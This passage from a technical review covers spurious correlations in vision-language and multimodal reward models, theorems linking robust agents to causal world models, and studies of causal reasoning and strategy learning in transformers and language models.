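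Larger models may still use the stable feature better. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models could distinguish pictures of a class from misleading pictures that contained only something associated with the class. Larger versions did consistently better. Like the improvement on CounterAnimal, this result shows that increasing the size of CLIP models can reduce the problem, but not that it removes the problem.

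### Turning real mistakes into tests

Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so there is no single label whose correlations a tester can look up. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the models' mistakes instead. They built a benchmark called SpuriVerse in five steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
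2. They asked GPT-4o which mistakes probably came from a spurious correlation, which left 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these and corrected the description of the misleading feature where necessary.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
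5. They kept a question if the misleading feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and ten generated pictures containing the misleading feature. In one kind of example, someone holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model's answer is that it is raining. In another, a person walking with ski poles appears to be skiing.

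Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows seven of them, with random questions from the same source benchmarks for comparison:

| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
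| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original pictures was 37.9%, slightly worse than guessing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the current generation. Size made no consistent difference within the two families. The larger Llama model answered eight fewer of the 124 original questions correctly than the smaller Llama, and the larger Qwen model answered five more than the smaller Qwen.

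The low scores partly reflect how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. GPT-4o had already got every one of them wrong, so its 15.3% score comes entirely from questions it got right on another attempt. Other models are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often shortcuts cause mistakes in normal use. The 124 questions are about 0.2% of the questions in the first selection step, though the strict selection probably left out many other cases.

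When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, GPT-4o's score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Neither model's score on ordinary questions changed by more than about 2 points. The models could evidently use more of the picture than their first answers suggested, though they still made many mistakes.

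### Fine-tuning on misleading pictures

Yang and colleagues also trained two of the models further on some of the misleading features and tested them on different ones, so the models couldn't improve just by learning to ignore particular features, such as umbrellas.

| Further training | Qwen 7B, misleading | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Llama 11B, misleading | Llama 11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
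| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on new misleading features but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene.

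Another explanation is that they learned to reject the obvious answer. The most striking feature suggests the wrong answer in all the misleading examples and all the test examples. Avoiding that answer would work well on both but fail on ordinary questions, where an umbrella often does mean rain. The results fit this explanation too, and mixing in ordinary questions recovered only about half of Qwen's loss. A test where the striking feature is misleading in half the pictures and helpful in the rest would better distinguish the two explanations.

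### Reward models that ignore the picture

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a score intended to reflect human preferences. A multimodal reward model scores answers to questions about pictures, so it should check each answer against the picture. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that such models can learn to judge mostly by the text.

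Each training example contains a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the loss for one example is

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This loss is small whenever the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, whatever the reason. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on three preference datasets and tested each version on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two.

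Reward models trained and tested on text alone, with the pictures removed, lost an average of just 1.2 points on data from their own dataset. On POVID, one of the three datasets, the text alone gave 99.5% accuracy. POVID's creators made rejected answers by adding false details to correct ones, which left patterns in the wording. A model trained on POVID with pictures scored 100% on new POVID examples but 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, in one test on another dataset.

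Answer length was part of the shortcut, but whether longer or shorter answers were preferred depended on the dataset. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's examples and in 67.8% of RLHF-V's, another of the datasets. Text-only models still did well after Li and colleagues balanced the test answers by length, so the models must also have used subtler patterns.

Li and colleagues investigated when the shortcut fails by dividing each unfamiliar test set into examples that a text-only model got right and examples it got wrong. The model trained with pictures was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. Some of those examples may have been difficult for any model, but the size of the difference suggests that the text strongly influenced the scores.

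Their correction trains a text-only model alongside the main one. If the losses on an example are L for the main model and Lₜ for the text-only model, the example's weight in the main model's training is

Lₜ/(L + Lₜ).

Suppose the main model's loss on an example is 0.6. If the example is easy to predict from the text alone and the text-only model's loss is 0.1, the weight is 0.14. If the text is misleading and the text-only loss is 2, the weight is 0.77. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text isn't enough.

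With the correction, the largest model's average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while its accuracy on new data from the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. The largest model gained the most, so it still needed the correction despite its size. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on one dataset and report that it wasn't the decisive factor.

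The correction also improved the answers that the reward model selected. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. On a test of general visual abilities, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without this selection, 39.9 when the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the answers, and 44.5 when the corrected version picked them.

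This method resembles Just Train Twice, since both give more weight to examples that a limited model gets wrong. It doesn't need labels for individual shortcuts, but it relies on knowing that a good judge must look at the picture. It might not remove a shortcut in the picture itself.

### When the training data are undisclosed

The experiments on sketches were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI's training set for CLIP is proprietary, so Fang and colleagues had to use other datasets to investigate why CLIP is robust. The same problem affects tests of any model whose developer doesn't disclose the training data.

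A model may score well on unusual pictures because it relies on stable features, or because its training data included similar pictures or the test itself. SpuriVerse takes its original questions from existing benchmarks, so later models may have trained on some of them. A low score is clearer evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a shortcut or general difficulty.

Paired pictures provide better evidence. If a model's answer is usually "sunny" for a picture without an umbrella and "rainy" for an otherwise identical picture with one, the umbrella probably affects its answers, whatever its training data contained. Matching the pictures is hard when an image generator makes each one from a separate description. Even perfectly matched pictures can't show how strongly umbrellas predicted rain in the training data. And if a newer model passes the test, outsiders can't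 tell whether broader data, a larger network or training on similar questions caused the improvement.

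## Can a learner trained only on prediction acquire a causal model?

CACM gets its causal knowledge from a user, who specifies how each attribute relates to the label. A network trained only to predict starts without such knowledge but might acquire it. Its training data may describe experiments, or cover so many conditions that predicting well requires a model of what causes what. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns purely observational data.

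One way to test whether a system has learned causal knowledge is to see how it responds to interventions. For example, a doctor who knows what a disease causes can adjust patients' treatment as soon as she hears that everyone on the ward has been cured of it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adjusts well enough to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

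### What the theorem says

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Predicting a label fits this description if the utility is the negative of the loss. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value. For example, a local intervention can fix the value, shift it by a constant or flip it from 0 to 1. A mixture of local interventions applies each with some probability. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions that make one variable depend on another, because these could create a cycle, and ruling out cycles would require knowing the causal graph in advance.

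Let π_σ be the agent's policy under intervention σ. The main condition is that for every mixture of local interventions,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ.

For almost all environments that meet the theorem's other assumptions, these policies and the utility function are enough to recover an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the utility. The model can include variables the agent never observes. The error in each of its conditional probabilities is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ when δ is small.

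### Recovering a causal relation from decisions

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who decides whether to prescribe a painkiller but can't observe two diseases, X and Y, that affect how well it works. We can add some invented numbers for the painkiller's benefit minus its cost:

| | Y absent | Y present |
|---|---|---|
| X absent | −1 | 1 |
| X present | 1 | 2 |

A researcher knows these values but not how common Y is, or whether X causes Y. Suppose 20% of patients have Y once everyone has been cured of X. The painkiller's average value is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an ideal doctor withholds it. On a ward where everyone has Y but not X, the average value is 1, so the doctor prescribes the painkiller.

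Now suppose a share q of the patients come from the first ward and the rest from the second, and the doctor makes one decision for the whole group. The average value is 1 − 1.6q, so the doctor stops prescribing when q passes 0.625. The researcher sees only this switch, but can infer from it that the value on the first ward is −0.375/0.625 = −0.6, and therefore that 20% of the patients there have Y.

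The researcher then repeats the procedure for an intervention that gives everyone X. If half of these patients have Y, the average value is 1.5. When the researcher mixes them with patients who have neither disease, the decision switches at q = 0.4, and the researcher can calculate from this that 50% of the patients given X have Y. Y is more common when an intervention gives everyone X than when it removes X, so X causes Y.

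An imperfect doctor may switch too early or too late. If the regret can be up to 0.08, the first switch may come anywhere between 0.575 and 0.675, and the estimate of 20% becomes a range of 13% to 26%. With a maximum regret of 0.04, the range is 17% to 23%, about half as wide, which matches the linear growth in the theorem.

A researcher can miss a causal relation when regret is large. At a regret of 0.08, the estimate for patients with X ranges from 31% to 72%, which doesn't overlap with the range for patients without X. At 0.2, the range is 8% to 100% for patients with X and 0% to 33% for patients without it. These ranges overlap, so the researcher can't tell whether X affects Y. The graph recovered in the proof may therefore omit weak causal relations, though it contains no false ones.

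Richens and Everitt tested a similar procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two binary variables. The procedure found the right graph in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions.

The paper also proves the converse. An approximate causal model that includes all common causes is enough to derive low-regret policies for these interventions, and the regret grows linearly with the model's error. The same model works for other utility functions that depend on the same variables.

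### The assumptions

The theorem requires several things besides low regret:

- **The decision doesn't affect the environment.** More precisely, it affects no variable that in turn influences the utility. Classification usually meets this condition, but a robot moving objects doesn't.
- **The best policy depends on the distribution.** If the agent could observe everything that determines its utility, one policy would be best under every distribution. It would then have no need to know how the variables affect each other.
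- **The agent responds to the specified shift.** Its policy takes a description of the intervention as an input, in addition to its usual observations.
- **The environment isn't one of the rare exceptions.** If X changes only the variance of Y, for instance, and the utility is the decision plus Y, then no decision reveals that X affects Y. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution.

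The third assumption is the most contentious. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls it unnatural because real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. This answers the objection to the claim that the knowledge is necessary. But it also means we can infer little from the theorem about whether a real system could detect the shift.

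"Robust" also has a stronger meaning here than it did for invariant predictors. In the earlier linear example, predicting from X1 alone gives an error of 10 whether or not X2 changes sign. Someone who knew about the sign change could reverse the weight on X2 and get an error of 0.91. Predicting from X1 alone therefore has a regret of about 9.1, even though it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what will change. Avoiding a spurious feature can be much easier than adapting to every change in it, and the theorem applies only to adapting.

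### What it doesn't show

The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, so it can't show that training on prediction produces one, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee the required robustness. In their example, a learner given only pairs of features and labels can't infer which causes the other without further assumptions, so it can't determine how to respond to interventions on each.

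A learner can be robust to a few shifts without having a full causal model. A classifier that looks only at a cow's shape may work against any background, but its decisions contain no information about why cows stand on pasture. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the complete causal graph.

The result also concerns behaviour rather than internal mechanisms. The forum post argues that "world model" is a misleading name, because reconstructing a causal graph from an agent's decisions doesn't show that the agent uses such a graph internally. It compares this with reconstructing a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't show that the person calculates utilities. This seems right, but an agent's decisions may contain enough information to predict how it will behave after a shift.

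### From new environments to new goals

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the first assumption by proving a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses its tools. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's decisions provide enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

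Other work replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps. They assume that for each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

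√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. In the proof, the agent receives goals that it can meet in either of two ways, and its choice is used to infer which way is more likely to succeed. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, and these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

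In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals and so violated the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

But this kind of model isn't enough for every shift. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the pair, but almost any such pattern of changes would be equally possible if Y affected X instead. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Competence at many tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system will cope when a mechanism changes.

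*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the conditions again. Its theorem requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, and it allows agents that choose at random. Part of the error in the recovered model shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with longer goals. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered model describes the effects of interventions. It generally doesn't determine counterfactuals.

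Nayebi also extends the argument to agents that can't see the full state. These agents must remember whatever distinctions their tasks depend on. He points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes situations its goals never test. The same limit applies to deployment, since a benchmark can show only that an agent has the knowledge the benchmark's tasks require.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

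A system could also learn how to find causal relations rather than learn one particular causal model. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can do this from recorded data alone, and compares it to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about other people's experiments.

The simplest task has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The learner is a transformer trained only to predict the expert's actions, and it never acts during training.

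In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and in the hardest version D itself was the best variable to change. During testing, the learner had to run its own experiments and use the results. It earned close to the highest possible reward in both kinds of test.

Because simpler rules could also have earned some reward, Lampinen and colleagues compared the learner's choices with those of four such rules. Two repeated or reversed whichever earlier intervention had seemed most effective, and two relied on correlations between the variables. The learner's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules.

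The learner could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert experimented only on those. The learner soon did the same with combinations of variables that had never appeared together in training.

This result fits Pearl's causal hierarchy, although it looks like a counterexample to his claim that a system trained to optimize some property of observed data remains at the level of association. The recordings show what happened when someone set a variable, so they contain information about interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because we read the paper instead of writing it. Their result does show that a learner trained only on prediction can extract a usable method from such data, which Pearl's argument might lead a reader to doubt.

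Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are small and have no cycles, that few experiments are possible, and that the learner has exactly the right inputs and outputs for the number of variables. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems with some active training to develop more reliable causal strategies. The expert also behaved almost optimally and demonstrated the whole method every time. Ordinary text is less systematic, although it includes many accounts of experiments and of people debugging computer programs.

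### When two explanations fit the reward

Experiments help only if they separate the possible explanations. In another task, a learner had to pick the object that differed from the rest, and in training that object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The learner couldn't tell from the data which property mattered, just as a learner couldn't tell from the pooled digits whether shape or colour was stable.

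Lampinen and colleagues trained learners to predict a written explanation as well as the expert's actions. Some learners were given explanations that mentioned only shape, others only colour or only texture. In the test, one object had a unique shape, another a unique colour and a third a unique texture. The learners consistently chose the object that was unique in the property their explanations had mentioned. The explanations supplied information missing from the examples, but whoever wrote them had to know which property mattered, so this is another way of giving a learner outside knowledge.

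*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, with a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's rewards were the same whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and continued to the end.

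This agent had learned by acting, not by watching recordings. It had learned a good deal about how its actions affected the game, but it still hadn't learned whether the reward came from reaching the coin or reaching the end, because the two always happened together in its training levels. Moving the coin in some of those levels would have separated the two.

### Causal reasoning in language models

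Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model could change the colour, shape or texture of one of three identical objects and learn whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different property.

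The prompt contained four complete example games. The rewarded property in each was one of the same two, such as colour or shape, and in the test it was the third. The model could apply the strategy to the new property if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. With neither, it could still succeed at some new games that used the first two properties, but it failed to generalize to the third.

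The model's performance depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar properties. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right property, the model did much worse when texture was the new property. The expert always tested texture last, so these examples never showed a test of texture or more than one failed experiment. The model seems to have needed a fairly complete demonstration.

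Inferring causes from stated correlations is a different skill, because the model can't run experiments. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this skill called Corr2Cause. Each question lists which variables are correlated or independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and that no other variables are involved. If A caused C and C caused B, or if C caused both A and B, then A and B would normally be correlated. The remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C. This inference makes the usual assumption that independences reflect missing causal links, and it doesn't depend on the variables' names.

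The 17 language models in the original test scored close to chance. Further training on such questions raised their scores, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to questions with renamed variables or different wording. The models had apparently learned patterns in the wording, a kind of shortcut. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

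The results of the two tests are compatible. Chinchilla had examples of a procedure to follow and could get new information from its own experiments, while Corr2Cause requires a formal deduction from a fixed list of facts. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so neither alone shows whether it has a general ability to reason about causes.

### Inferring the environment from context

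A deployed model usually has to infer which environment it is in. Richens and Everitt's theorem avoids this problem by giving the agent the intervention as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own history, so any information about the current environment must be in their memory. For a language model, the examples and earlier messages in the prompt can serve as this memory.

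Ordinary predictive training can teach a model to use such information if each training sequence comes from a single environment. Suppose shape matches a digit's label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour matches it 90% of the time in half the sequences and 10% in the other half. For the first picture in a sequence, colour doesn't help predict the label, so the best prediction follows shape and is right 75% of the time.

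If colour then fails to match the label in the first two pictures, the odds are 81 to 1 that the sequence has reversed colours. The best prediction for the third picture is the opposite of what its colour suggests, and this prediction is right about 90% of the time. A model that minimizes its average prediction error over such sequences should learn to make this adjustment, even if nobody labels the environments.

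Unlabelled pictures can also help identify the environment. Shape and colour agree in 70% of the pictures in one environment and 30% in the other, where the colours are reversed. If shape and colour disagree in seven of ten pictures, the odds are about 30 to 1 in favour of the reversed environment.

This works because both environments occurred in training. In coloured MNIST, however, the reversed colours appear only at deployment. A model that had learned to distinguish only the two training environments would infer from the many mismatches that it was in the one where colour is less reliable. It would still predict from colour and be right only 10% of the time. A real network might extrapolate better than this ideal predictor, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

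The five-variable task of Lampinen and colleagues is an experimental example of inference from context. The learner's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could find out about each new graph only from the observations in its memory. When the researchers removed the experiments at the start of each episode from both training and testing, it performed much worse. Letting it watch the variables without changing them helped a little, but it still did far worse than when it could intervene.

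The variety of training environments also mattered. The original training set had 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the learner still handled some new causal relations, though less well. With 195, it generalized poorly and showed signs of overfitting as training continued, even though the strengths of the causal relations varied without limit.
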